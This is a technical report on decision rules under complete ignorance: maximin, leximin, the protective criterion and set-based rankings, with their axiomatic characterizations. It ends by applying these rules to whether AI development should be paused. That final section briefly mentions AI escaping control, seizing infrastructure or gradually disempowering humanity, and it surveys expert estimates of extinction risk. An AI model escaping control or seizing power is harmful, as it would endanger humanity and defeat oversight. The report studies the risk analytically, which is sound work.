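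The two independence axioms explain most of the difference between DiscriMin and LexiMin. Fortemps and Pirlot show that only LexiMin and its strict part (the same relation without ties) satisfy translation invariance, strong reversal and independence for equal ranks. Weakest weak reversal only ensures that an act ties with itself. LexiMin therefore differs from DiscriMin mainly by identifying shared outcomes by rank instead of by state.

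The proof for LexiMin takes two acts, a and b, whose sorted lists first differ at a place where a has the lower outcome. By independence for equal ranks, we can change all the earlier, shared outcomes to 1. We then subtract a's lowest outcome from every outcome of both acts, so that a's lowest outcome becomes 0 and b gives more than 0 everywhere. If a ranked at least as high as b, then by strong reversal we could reverse the ranking by making a worse in the state where it gives 0. But no outcome is below 0, so b ranks higher.

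The last step has a gap. It shows that a does not rank at least as high as b and concludes that b ranks higher, but the two acts might not be comparable. Fortemps and Pirlot do not list completeness among their axioms. A relation that never ranks anything at least as high as anything else would satisfy all of them, because each has the form "if a ranks at least as high as b, then ...". Requiring any two different acts to be comparable closes the gap. Transitivity does not need to be assumed, because the proofs determine each comparison separately.

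Strong reversal is a much more demanding axiom than convexity. Suppose that a gives 1 in each of a thousand states and b gives 0.01 in each. Strong reversal requires that lowering a's outcome far enough in any one state would make b preferable. This is already most of what a cautious rule recommends, so it can't do much to persuade someone who doubts such rules, but Fortemps and Pirlot don't intend it to. They say their axioms are meant to help people decide which procedure suits a given problem, not to be principles of rationality. A person can consider whether one total failure should outweigh everything else without knowing any of the theory, and can judge from her answer whether any of the three rules suits her.

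### Breaking ties without counting states

Someone who has settled on maximin but wants to break its ties can't use leximin as it stands if she also accepts state duplication. The leximin preferences she can keep are exactly those of the protective criterion.

Whenever the protective criterion ranks x above y, leximin does too. Splitting states doesn't change the protective criterion's ranking, so leximin still ranks x above y however the chooser splits them. Now suppose the protective criterion ties two different acts, x and y. Over the states in which they differ, both have the same worst outcome, but in different states. If the chooser splits one of those states where x has this outcome into enough parts, x's sorted list will contain more copies of it than y's, and leximin will rank y above x. Splitting one where y has it into enough parts makes leximin rank x above y.

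Blume and colleagues compare two acts that give (30, 60, 10, 50) and (30, 10, 70, 10) across four states. Leximin ranks the first higher because it gives the lowest payoff, 10, in only one state, while the second gives it in two. If the chooser splits state 3 into three states, the first act gives 10 in three states and leximin ranks the second higher. The protective criterion ties the acts both before and after the split.

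So what leximin adds to the protective criterion depends entirely on the list of states. This fits a result by Mackenzie (2024), who, according to *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), derived leximin from an axiom of maximal risk aversion, in a model with a single probability measure and several utility functions that the chooser consults in order. One can describe leximin as the rule of someone who thinks all the states on her list are equally likely and minimizes the probability of the worst outcome, then of the next worst. She prefers (0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0) because its chance of 0 is one-third instead of two-thirds. A person who accepts state duplication because she has no probabilities can't reason this way.

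Luce and Raiffa suggested repairing maximin by removing dominated acts. The protective criterion goes further, ranking (0, 2, 2) above (0, 1, 10) although neither dominates the other.

The least attractive feature of the protective criterion is that it declares ties too easily. It ties (0, 100) with (1, 0) because the two acts give 0 in different states. It also ties (0, 100) with (100, 0), which is clearly better than (1, 0). Most people would conclude that (0, 100) is better than (1, 0), and leximin ranks them that way. The protective criterion would too if its indifference were transitive.

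Breaking the remaining ties by comparing best outcomes, so that (0, 100) beats (1, 0), produces a cycle. The rule ranks (0, 2, 2) above (0, 1, 10) because the worst outcome in states 2 and 3 is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. It ranks (0, 1, 10) above (5, 0, 0) because 10 is more than 5, and (5, 0, 0) above (0, 2, 2) because 5 is more than 2. The proof of the protective criterion's theorem shows that no other way of favouring (0, 100) is compatible with the rest of the axioms either.

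For someone who accepts state duplication, the protective criterion is therefore the better of the two ways to break maximin's ties. Its drawback is intransitive indifference, which can leave her unable to act on an advantage as large as 100 against 1. If she finds this drawback too serious, the tie between (0, 100) and (1, 0) is a reason to reconsider state duplication. She can then use leximin if she can say which list of states is the right one.

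## 1984–2026: Theorems without shared outcomes, finite tables or states

Someone who can't say which list of states is right might describe each act by its set of possible outcomes instead of by states, so that (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) both become {0, 1}. Other theorists kept the states but dropped a different assumption of the earlier theorems, such as the assumption that the table is finite or that the same outcomes are possible in every state. The axioms then often lead to different rules, or no longer single out any rule.

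### Acts without states

Pattanaik and Peleg (1984), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of the Lexicographic Maximin Extension of an Ordering*, point out that any list of states may be arbitrary. A season's rain might be anywhere from 5 to 40 inches, and a farmer need not divide that range into inadequate, adequate and excessive. The list may also be too long to use. Suppose a committee draws up a shortlist from which a large electorate will pick the winner, as seems to have happened in Israel's pre-Eurovision song contests. A committee member could in principle work out the winner for every way the electorate might vote, but may consider only which songs could win from each shortlist.

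Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) mention in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that using sets also suits anyone who accepts state duplication, because a set records which outcomes are possible but not how many states give each one.

Leximin can be adapted to sets by listing each outcome in a set once, from worst to best, and comparing two sets' lists at the first place where they differ. The set with the better outcome there ranks higher. If one list ends before they differ, the set with the longer list ranks higher. So {2} ranks above {1, 5}, and {1, 5} ranks above both {1, 3, 9} and {1}.

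Pattanaik and Peleg characterize this rule with four axioms for the case where no two outcomes are equally good.

| Axiom | Requirement | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gärdenfors principle | Adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes it worse. | {1, 3} ranks above {1} and below {3}. |
| Extension | If one set ranks above another, it still does after both gain a new outcome that is worse than everything in either. | {4} ranks above {3, 4}, so {1, 4} ranks above {1, 3, 4}. |
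| Strong Fishburn monotonicity | If two sets have no outcome in common, adding the same new outcome to both leaves their ranking unchanged. | {2, 4} against {1, 4} comes out like {2} against {1}. |
| Neutrality | Only the order of the outcomes in the two sets matters. | {2} against {1, 100} comes out like {2} against {1, 3}. |

If there are at least four outcomes, leximin is the only ordering of sets that satisfies all four axioms. The main step of the proof shows that a middling certainty beats any set with something worse in it:

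1. By the Gärdenfors principle, {2} ranks above {1, 2}, which ranks above {1}. Adding 4 to {2} and {1}, {2, 4} ranks above {1, 4} by monotonicity.
2. By the Gärdenfors principle, {4} ranks above {3, 4}. By extension, {1, 4} ranks above {1, 3, 4}.
3. By transitivity, {2, 4} ranks above {1, 3, 4}. By monotonicity we can remove the 4 from both, so {2} ranks above {1, 3}.
4. By neutrality, {2} also ranks above {1, 1,000,000}.

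Extension introduces the pessimism. Leximax satisfies the other three axioms but violates extension, because it ranks {1, 3, 4} above {1, 4}. Adding 3 to {4} clearly makes the set worse, but adding 3 to {1, 4} puts a middling outcome between a bad one and a good one, and an optimist could welcome it. Extension requires the chooser to rank the larger set lower in both cases, so anyone who doubts leximin has good reason to doubt extension.

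For cases where some outcomes are equally good, Pattanaik and Peleg add a fifth axiom, union. Under this axiom, if a single outcome ranks above each of two sets, it also ranks above the two combined. They did not know whether union follows from the other axioms.

### Why independence has to be limited

Extension and monotonicity are both restricted versions of a simpler axiom, independence, under which adding the same new outcome to two sets never reverses a strict ranking. Leximin violates independence because it ranks {1, 3} above {1}, but adding 4 to both reverses the ranking, putting {1, 4} above {1, 3, 4}.

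Anyone who accepts the Gärdenfors principle must accept some restriction. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that no ordering of all the sets formed from six or more outcomes satisfies both that principle and independence (recounted in Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester 2012, *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information*). The proof first shows that only a set's best and worst outcomes could affect its ranking. Since {1, 2} ranks above {1}, adding 4 to both puts {1, 2, 4} at least as high as {1, 4}. Since {4} ranks above {2, 4}, adding 1 to both puts {1, 4} at least as high as {1, 2, 4}. So the two sets tie, and the same reasoning shows that any set ties with the set containing only its best and worst outcomes.

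Now take the outcomes 1 to 6 and compare {3} with {2, 5}.

- If {3} ranks at least as high, then {4} ranks strictly above {2, 5}. Adding 1 puts {1, 4} at least as high as {1, 2, 5}, which ties with {1, 5}. But {1, 5} ties with {1, 4, 5}, which the Gärdenfors principle ranks above {1, 4}.
- If {2, 5} ranks higher, adding 6 puts {2, 5, 6} at least as high as {3, 6}. But {2, 5, 6} ties with {2, 3, 6}, which the Gärdenfors principle ranks below {3, 6}.

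Both cases lead to a contradiction. One can avoid it by restricting independence, as leximin does, or by giving up the Gärdenfors principle, as maximin does when it ranks {1} and {1, 4} equally.

Ben Larbi and colleagues restrict independence in a different way. Their first axiom is Arrow and Hurwicz's condition of consistent choice. Under their second, if everything in one set is at least as good as everything in another, the first set must still rank at least as high after both gain the same outcome. The second axiom doesn't apply to {4} and {2, 5}, because neither set is entirely above the other, so the contradiction doesn't arise. But it does apply to {2, 4} and {4}, and to {1} and {1, 2}, which is enough to make {1, 2, 4} tie with {1, 4}. They prove that a rule satisfies both axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their worst and best outcomes alone and never ranks an act lower when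 either improves.

Leximin over sets must therefore violate the second axiom. Everything in {1, 2, 4} is at least as good as 1, so after adding 3 to both {1, 2, 4} and {1}, the axiom ranks {1, 2, 3, 4} at least as high as {1, 3}. But leximin ranks {1, 3} higher because its second-worst outcome is 3 instead of 2.

A strict version of the axiom also excludes maximin. It requires {1, 5} to rank strictly above {1, 4} because 5 is better than 4, but maximin ties them. Hurwicz rules that give weight to both the worst and best outcomes satisfy the strict version, as does the rule that breaks maximin's ties by the best outcome.

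### What merging outcomes costs

Turning acts into sets of outcomes makes state duplication automatic, because a copied state adds no new outcome. But it also merges states that aren't copies. In Pattanaik and Peleg's example, (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2) both become {0, 2}. A ranking of sets therefore can't place the second act above the first, even though the second is better in state 1 and equal elsewhere.

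Leximin over sets is therefore a different rule from leximin over states, and the two can rank the same two acts in opposite orders.

| Comparison | Leximin over states | Leximin over sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1, 1) against (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) higher | Tie |
| (2, 0, 2) against (0, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 2) higher | Tie |
| (1, 2, 3) against (1, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) higher | (1, 1, 3) higher |

The last row shows the most serious problem. Raising the outcome in state 2 from 1 to 2 makes no state worse, but it turns {1, 3} into {1, 2, 3}, which leximin ranks lower. The rule therefore violates even weak dominance, which maximin satisfies.

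Any ordering of sets satisfies ordering, symmetry and state duplication when applied to acts with states. By Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem, if it also satisfied weak dominance, it could depend only on the best and worst outcomes. So every ordering of sets that takes middle outcomes into account must sometimes rank an act lower after its outcomes improve in some states and worsen in none.

This is not an objection if the chooser really has no states, because she then can't tell that one act is an improvement on another. Ben Larbi and his co-authors describe an act that might yield A or C and another that might yield B or D, where A is best and D is worst. If A and B occur in one state and C and D in the other, the first act is better in both. Without states, nothing connects A with B or C with D, so she can't use that argument for the first act.

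Pattanaik and Peleg mention that labelling each outcome with its act and state, and treating all the labelled outcomes as different, could recover some of the lost information. But this reintroduces the states and the question of how to list them. So leximin over sets avoids the problem of choosing a list only for someone who couldn't have made one anyway. Someone who could make a list but distrusts it would sometimes have to prefer (1, 1, 3) to (1, 2, 3).

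### Averages instead of extremes

Gravel, Marchant and Sen (2018), in *Conditional expected utility criteria for decision making under ignorance or objective ambiguity*, criticize most rules for ranking sets, including leximin, as "extremist". One example compares an act that yields either $1 or $1,000,000 with an act that could yield any whole number of dollars from $0 to $999,999. Maximin, maximax and leximin all choose the first act because its worst and best outcomes are each a dollar higher. Gravel and his co-authors think there is a convincing case for the second, arguing that it makes a larger gain likelier on average.

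The arithmetic doesn't quite support them. The first act averages $500,000.50 and the second $499,999.50, so someone who values every dollar equally and averages over the set would also choose the first. Their argument works only if each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the amount, for example, the first act's average utility is 500.5 and the second's is about 667.

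Their alternative gives every outcome x a utility u(x) and a positive number p(x) for its plausibility. The score of a set A is

score(A) = sum of p(x)u(x) over A ÷ sum of p(x) over A.

If every outcome is equally plausible, the score is the plain average. If instead A contains a utility of 0 with plausibility 1 and a utility of 6 with plausibility 2, its score is 12 ÷ 3 = 4. Adding a utility of 3 with plausibility 1 lowers the score to 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75.

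Under this rule, the combination of two sets with no outcome in common always scores between the two, or the same as both if they tie. Leximin can rank the combination below both sets. For example, it ranks {1, 2, 3} below both {2} and {1, 3}. The theorem of Gravel and his co-authors uses a richness condition that excludes leximin. Roughly, the condition requires that there always be sets that can be combined with a better or worse set to make the result exactly as good as a given set in between. Leximin fails it because no amount of good outcomes can make up for a worse minimum.

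Their other complaint is that maximin, maximax and leximin don't allow for different attitudes to ignorance. Under any one of these rules, everyone who prefers more money to less must rank monetary acts identically. The complaint doesn't apply to the Hurwicz rule, because people can use different values of α.

The main example is a government that is considering limits on carbon emissions and has several scientific estimates of future warming but no clear idea of the underlying states. The plausibility numbers let it trust some estimates more than others. This makes the rule practical, but a government that can assign such numbers is no longer completely ignorant. If it uses equal plausibilities to express ignorance, it faces the same difficulty as leximin over sets, since improving (0, 0, 4) to (0, 1, 4) lowers the average of the possible outcomes from 2 to 1.67.

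### Infinitely many acts or states

With finitely many states, maximin always ranks an act above another that is worse in every state. Mosquera and colleagues show that this fails when there are infinitely many. In their example, the acts and the states are both the whole numbers, including the negative ones. The utility of act a in state s is

arctan(a − s).

The arctangent function rises from −π/2 towards π/2 without reaching either. Each act's utility therefore approaches −π/2 as the state number increases, but never reaches it. No act has a worst outcome, so maximin must be applied to the greatest lower bound of each act's utilities, which is always −π/2. All the acts tie, although act 2 is better than act 1 in every state, act 3 is better than act 2 in every state, and so on.

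The advantage of act 2 over act 1 is about 0.32 in state 0 but about 0.0001 in state 100, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The two acts would tie even if they were the only ones available, so the tie doesn't depend on having infinitely many acts. Having infinitely many acts can also leave maximin with nothing to select. This happens if act n gives n/(n + 1) in every state, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each act is better than the one before.

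Milnor's and Maskin's theorems both use strict dominance, so neither carries over unchanged. Mosquera and his co-authors replace it with an axiom about which acts a rule must include instead of which it must exclude. Their theorem says that maximin is the only rule, for any number of acts and states, that satisfies these nine axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Anonymity | Relabelling acts or states makes no difference. |
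| Independence of irrelevant actions | If a menu shrinks but keeps some selected acts, the rule selects exactly those. |
| Inheritance of non-emptiness | If the rule selects something, it still does after finitely many acts join the menu. |
| Inclusion of weak dominators | If the rule selects an act, it also selects any act that weakly dominates it. |
| Duplication of states | Copying states makes no difference. |
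| Continuity | If the rule selects an act all along a convergent sequence of problems, it also selects the act in the limit. |
| Restricted non-emptiness | If a maximin act exists, the rule selects something. |
| Convexity | If the rule selects two acts and their average joins the menu, it selects the average. |
| One-state rationality | With a single state, the rule selects the acts with the highest utility. |

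Restricted non-emptiness excludes rules that avoid violating other axioms by selecting nothing. For example, a rule that follows maximin when every act is constant, and otherwise selects nothing, violates only this axiom and inheritance of non-emptiness. Restricted non-emptiness looks suspicious because it mentions maximin in a theorem that is supposed to derive it, but it doesn't specify which acts to select, and it is unnecessary when the menu is finite.

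A referee complained that maximin is unappealing if it can select an act that is worse than another in every state. Mosquera and his co-authors defend the selection as cautious, but that defence is harder to accept here than for maximin's usual ties, because the chooser does better with act 2 whichever state is true.

Leximin isn't an easy substitute, because it is hard to define when there are infinitely many states. It sorts each act's outcomes starting with the worst, and the acts in the arctangent example have no worst outcome.

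### When outcomes depend on the state

Milnor's symmetry axiom lets the chooser swap the outcomes of any two states, which makes sense only if each outcome could occur in either state. Puppe and Schlag consider a firm whose payoff can be 0 or 1 in a recession, and 10, 20 or 25 in a boom.

| Act | Recession | Boom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | 0 | 20 |
| W | 1 | 10 |

Maximin chooses W, because 1 is more than 0. In this setting the worst outcome always comes in the recession, so the boom payoffs never matter, and acts with equal recession payoffs tie.

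Puppe and Schlag define a rule that does the reverse. It ranks acts by their worst payoff in the good states alone, and uses ordinary maximin only if there are no good states. It chooses V, because 20 is more than 10, yet it satisfies all seven of Milnor's axioms for maximin. An act that is better in every state is better in the good ones, copying a state doesn't change the ranking, and the average of two tied acts is no worse than either. The rule also satisfies symmetry, because the firm can swap one recession with another or one boom with another, but not a recession with a boom.

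By the same idea, a rule other than leximin can satisfy Maskin's axioms for leximin. Suppose a chooser applies leximin to the good states and, only if those tie, to the bad states. This rule is admissible, ignores shared outcomes, and uses only the order of the outcomes. It also satisfies weak pessimism, since it is cautious among the good states. But it chooses V, while ordinary leximin chooses W.

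The maximin theorem can be restored if the best outcome possible in any state is strictly better than the worst outcome possible in any other. The inequality must be strict, because if the only payoffs are 0 and 1 in one state and 1 and 20 in the other, the axioms still allow either ranking of (0, 20) and (1, 1).

Puppe and Schlag also need a milder form of the independence axiom they use for minimax regret, limited to mixing acts with a sure prospect. For example, payoffs might range from 0 to 12 in a recession and from 8 to 25 in a boom. Mixing each act with a sure 10, so that the original act has a one-tenth chance, turns V into (9, 11) and W into (9.1, 10). All these payoffs are possible in both states, so symmetry applies again and Milnor's proof shows that the mixed W ranks above the mixed V. By the independence axiom, the original W then ranks above the original V.

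Their economic example has overlapping ranges. Two firms sell the same product, which costs 1 to make, to a customer who will pay up to 4. The cheaper firm gets the sale, and equal prices split it. One firm knows nothing about what the other will charge. Its profits are as follows:

| Own price | Rival charges 0 | Rival charges 1 | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
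| 0 | −½ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |

Maximin rejects a price of 0 and ranks the other four equally, including a price of 1, which can never earn a profit. Minimax regret chooses 3. Leximin and the protective criterion both choose 2, because that price leaves only two states with no profit. Maximin is therefore not useful to a cautious firm here, even though the theorem that singles out maximin applies.

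### A weight for every rank

Dropping state duplication while keeping the states allows rules between the Laplace rule and leximin. Pettigrew's generalized Hurwicz rule, which gives a fixed weight to each place in an act's sorted list of outcomes, can provide them. In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, he makes the weights add up to 1 and finds them from simple comparisons. If a chooser is indifferent between (0, 0, 1) and a sure ¼, her weight on the best outcome is ¼. If she is also indifferent between (0, 1, 1) and a sure ½, her top two weights add up to ½, so her weight on the middle outcome is ¼ and her weight on the worst is ½.

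Leximin is a limiting case of this rule. Suppose every utility is a whole number from 0 to 9, and each weight is a tenth of the one before. With three states the weights are 100/111, 10/111 and 1/111. An act's score is then the three-digit number formed by its utilities in ascending order, divided by 111. The acts (2, 2, 9), (2, 5, 5) and (0, 8, 8) give 229, 255 and 088 before the division. The larger of two such numbers is the one with the larger digit in the first place where they differ. Leximin compares acts in the same way, so the two rules always agree on this scale.

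More generally, let each weight be r times the one before. If r is 1, this is the Laplace rule. For any two acts, the rule agrees with leximin once r is close enough to 0. r measures how readily a chooser lets a good outcome make up for a bad one. She prefers (0, x) to (1, 1) when x exceeds 2 if r is 1, 11 if r is 1/10, and 101 if r is 1/100.

No fixed set of weights reproduces leximin when utilities can be any real numbers. With two states, let w be the weight on the better outcome. If w is above zero, (0, 1) scores w and beats (w/2, w/2), although leximin prefers (w/2, w/2). If w is zero, (0, 1) ties with (0, 0), although leximin prefers (0, 1). This is because every weighted sum is continuous and leximin isn't.

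Someone who likes that every outcome counts in leximin but can't accept refusing a million for the sake of 0.00001 could therefore use a small positive r. She would still need a list of states and would give up separability and the option of using ordinal utility.

### Knowing which outcomes are likelier

Alcalde-Unzu and his co-authors return to sets of outcomes but relax the assumption of complete ignorance. Their chooser can rank an act's outcomes by likelihood, but she can't say how much more likely one is than another or compare likelihoods between acts. They write an act as a list that starts with its most likely outcome, so (3, 1) is more likely to yield 3 than 1.

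Even this much information creates a conflict between plausible axioms:

- Reordering says that an act improves when a better outcome changes places with a worse but likelier one.
- Dominance says that adding a least likely outcome improves an act if the outcome is better than all the others, and harms it if the outcome is worse than all the others.
- Composition says that if a is better than b, and c is better than d, then a followed by c is at least as good as b followed by d, provided that the joined acts have no outcomes in common.

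Three outcomes are enough to derive a contradiction. Dominance makes (1, 2) better than (1), and (3) better than (3, 2). Composition then makes (1, 2, 3) at least as good as (1, 3, 2), but reordering makes (1, 3, 2) strictly better than (1, 2, 3). Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues attribute the contradiction to composition, because an outcome added to the end of a long list matters less than one added to the end of a short list.

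They therefore begin with acts that have the same number of outcomes, and one of their theorems characterizes a version of leximin by four axioms. Two are the familiar axioms of independence, under which the chooser can ignore equally good outcomes in the same place on both lists, and neutrality, under which only the order of outcomes matters. Under the third, a sufficiently bad outcome in last place can always make an act worse than another. Under the fourth, a strict preference survives the addition of new outcomes no worse than the existing ones, if other outcomes placed before the new ones make them unlikely enough.

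The resulting rule compares worst outcomes first, like ordinary leximin. If they tie, it ranks the act whose worst outcome is less likely higher. It compares second-worst outcomes only if the worst ones also have the same place on the lists. For example, (5, 9, 1) and (9, 1, 7) both have a worst outcome of 1. Ordinary leximin ranks the second act higher because its second-worst outcome is 7, compared with 5 for the first. The likelihood version ranks the first act higher because 1 is its least likely outcome but the second most likely outcome of the other act.

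Alcalde-Unzu and his co-authors find it remarkable that their versions of dominance, independence and neutrality are compatible, given Kannai and Peleg's impossibility theorem. The extra information explains little of this compatibility. Their independence axiom applies only to acts with the same number of outcomes, whereas the impossibility proof compares sets of different sizes, {4} and {3} with {2, 5}. With the same restriction, ordinary leximin over sets satisfies all three axioms without any likelihoods.

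Independence and neutrality together still rule out any trade-off between how good an outcome is and how likely it is. Suppose (5, 1) tied with (4, 2). It would also tie with (4, 3) by neutrality, because 4 and 3 lie between 5 and 1 in the same order as 4 and 2. But (4, 3) is better than (4, 2) by independence, so (5, 1) cannot tie with both.

To allow compromises, Alcalde-Unzu and his co-authors weaken independence, replace neutrality and assume expected utility for lotteries with known chances. The resulting rules take a weighted average of the utilities, with larger weights on likelier outcomes. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, (5, 9, 1) scores 5.4 and (9, 1, 7) scores 6.2, so the ranking reverses. The weights look very much like probabilities, and Alcalde-Unzu and his co-authors suggest reading the rules as a form of subjective expected utility.

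## 2023–2026: Whether building or pausing AI is a choice under complete ignorance

Symmetry and state duplication are plausible only for someone who knows nothing about how likely the states are. A government deciding whether AI developers may keep building more capable systems or must pause can therefore rely on these axioms only if it is that ignorant. Rules that do without probabilities seem suited to this decision because one possible outcome is human extinction, and published estimates of its probability run from almost zero to almost 100%.

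### Build or Pause

The table below is an illustration made up for this report. Its numbers are ordinal, so higher numbers are better but the sizes of the gaps between them have no meaning. An outcome of 0 is a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

| Act | AI built now escapes control | AI built now is safe | A pause itself leads to catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build | 0 | 4 | 3 |
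| Pause | 2 | 2 | 0 |

PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* describes one way the third state could come about. PauseAI campaigns for a pause, but it accepts that a pause could last too long, and that humanity might meanwhile face another existential risk that AI could have helped it avoid. Build gives 3 in that state because safe AI averts the danger, though with some losses. The second column covers only cases in which both policies are safe, so that the states don't overlap. For simplicity, the table also assumes that at least one policy would avoid a catastrophe.

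Maximin ties the two acts because each has a worst outcome of 0. The protective criterion also ties them because their outcomes differ in every state, so no state is excluded from the comparison. Leximin compares (0, 3, 4) with (0, 2, 2) and ranks Build higher.

Without the third column, the acts would be (0, 4) and (2, 2), and all three rules would choose Pause. Under these rules, then, any possibility that a pause ends in catastrophe, however remote, removes the case for pausing. PauseAI's remedy is to state in advance that development should resume once it becomes possible to build provably safe AI. This might make the third state very unlikely, but it would change the ranking only if it made that state impossible.

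Build and Pause have the same worst outcome, and Build has the better best outcome. Hurwicz and Arrow's theorem therefore implies that every rule satisfying ordering, symmetry, state duplication and weak dominance ranks Build at least as high as Pause. Someone who accepts the table but thinks Pause is strictly better has to reject one of those axioms. The natural way to do so is to claim some knowledge of the probabilities, which usually means giving up symmetry.

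### Symmetry between two catastrophes

It is easier to see what symmetry requires by considering a third policy, under which the government lets developers build the AI but reserves it for emergencies. If the AI escapes control, catastrophe follows. Otherwise life goes on as it would under a pause, except that the AI averts any other danger that appears.

| Act | AI built now escapes control | AI built now is safe | A pause itself leads to catastrophe |
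| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Swapping the first and third columns turns each act into the other, so symmetry requires a tie. (The difficulty that Puppe and Schlag found with outcomes possible only in some states doesn't arise, because both 0 and 2 can occur in each of the states that trade places.)

Few people who have thought about AI would be indifferent here. A supporter of a pause would choose Pause, because she thinks an escape is more likely than a catastrophe that only AI could have prevented. Someone who expects AI to be safe and worries more about pandemics would choose Reserve. Both reject symmetry, and much of the argument about pausing is over which of them is right. Neither can consistently defend her policy with a theorem about complete ignorance, although an official who has listened to both and found them equally convincing perhaps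 could.

### How many ways there are to lose control

In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic warn that superhuman systems could hack, build bioweapons or seize critical infrastructure. David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, describes people gradually handing over more power as AI automates the economy. A chooser could count a violent seizure of control and a gradual handover as two states, with the same catastrophic outcome under Build and the same tolerable one under Pause. She could just as easily divide the third state according to whether AI would have averted a pandemic or a nuclear war.

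| List of states | Build | Pause | Leximin favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original three | (0, 4, 3) | (2, 2, 0) | Build |
| First state split | (0, 0, 4, 3) | (2, 2, 2, 0) | Pause |
| Third state split | (0, 4, 3, 3) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | Build |
| Both split | (0, 0, 4, 3, 3) | (2, 2, 2, 0, 0) | Build |

Leximin favours the act that is catastrophic in fewer of the listed states. If both acts are catastrophic in the same number of states, it compares their next-worst outcomes, which are 3 under Build and 2 under Pause. Maximin and the protective criterion rank the acts equally on all four lists.

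The general argument for state duplication is that anyone can split a state at will. A further problem with AI is that people have studied some states much more closely than others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collects the judgments of 272 experts, divides the risks of AI into 24 domains. Several domains can cause harm at once, so they aren't themselves states. If each domain either leads to catastrophe or doesn't, there are 2²⁴ (16,777,216) combinations, and only one is free of catastrophe. If a chooser used these combinations as her list of states, without an equally detailed catalogue of what could go wrong during a pause, leximin would favour Pause. That result would depend more on what researchers have chosen to study than on the danger itself.

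Some divisions of a state do add information. Suppose the chooser realizes that losing control might mean extinction, which she ranks at 0, or might leave people alive but permanently powerless, which she ranks at 1. Build then gives (0, 1, 4, 3) and Pause gives (2, 2, 2, 0), and leximin favours Pause. State duplication does not apply to this change, because the two parts of the old state have different outcomes under Build, a difference that matters to her and that the original table left out.

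Maskin's weakened form of state duplication, which leximin satisfies, doesn't settle which list to use either. It applies only when no outcome of one act is exactly as good as any outcome of the other, and the table treats the catastrophes that can follow Build and Pause as equally bad. If the catastrophe after a pause were slightly less bad, ranking at 1, Pause would give (2, 2, 1), the axiom would apply, and all three rules would choose Pause however the chooser split the states. If the catastrophe from building were the less bad one, they would all choose Build. But the two catastrophes are hard to rank differently if both mean that everybody dies.

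### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The rankings above assume that nobody has any idea how likely the three states are. Yet many people have put numbers on the first.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts carried out the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its invitation list.

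The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers given between 19 May and 10 June 2026 by a standing panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of the audience at an event at Harvard University.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Condition | Estimate |
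| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
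| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within a five-year period, by 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | The same | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Harvard audience, before the event | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | AI is "unimpeded" | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |

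Estimates vary widely around the medians. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, puts the probability at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, put the probability of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

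The table's first state concerns what would happen *if* developers built the AI now, but most of these figures are unconditional estimates, which also cover futures in which governments stop them. Someone who thinks governments have an even chance of stopping AI safely, and who gives a 10% probability of catastrophe overall, must think the probability is 20% if governments don't stop it. Such intervention is plausible. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

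The Harvard question comes closer to conditioning on Build, but its audience chose to attend an event about existential risk. The study of 24 domains also gives conditional estimates. If developers and governments carry on as usual, its experts estimate at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in each of 18 domains. With "pragmatic mitigations", five domains stay above 10%, and all 24 stay above 5%. But a catastrophe in that study can mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than an outcome scored 0 in the table.

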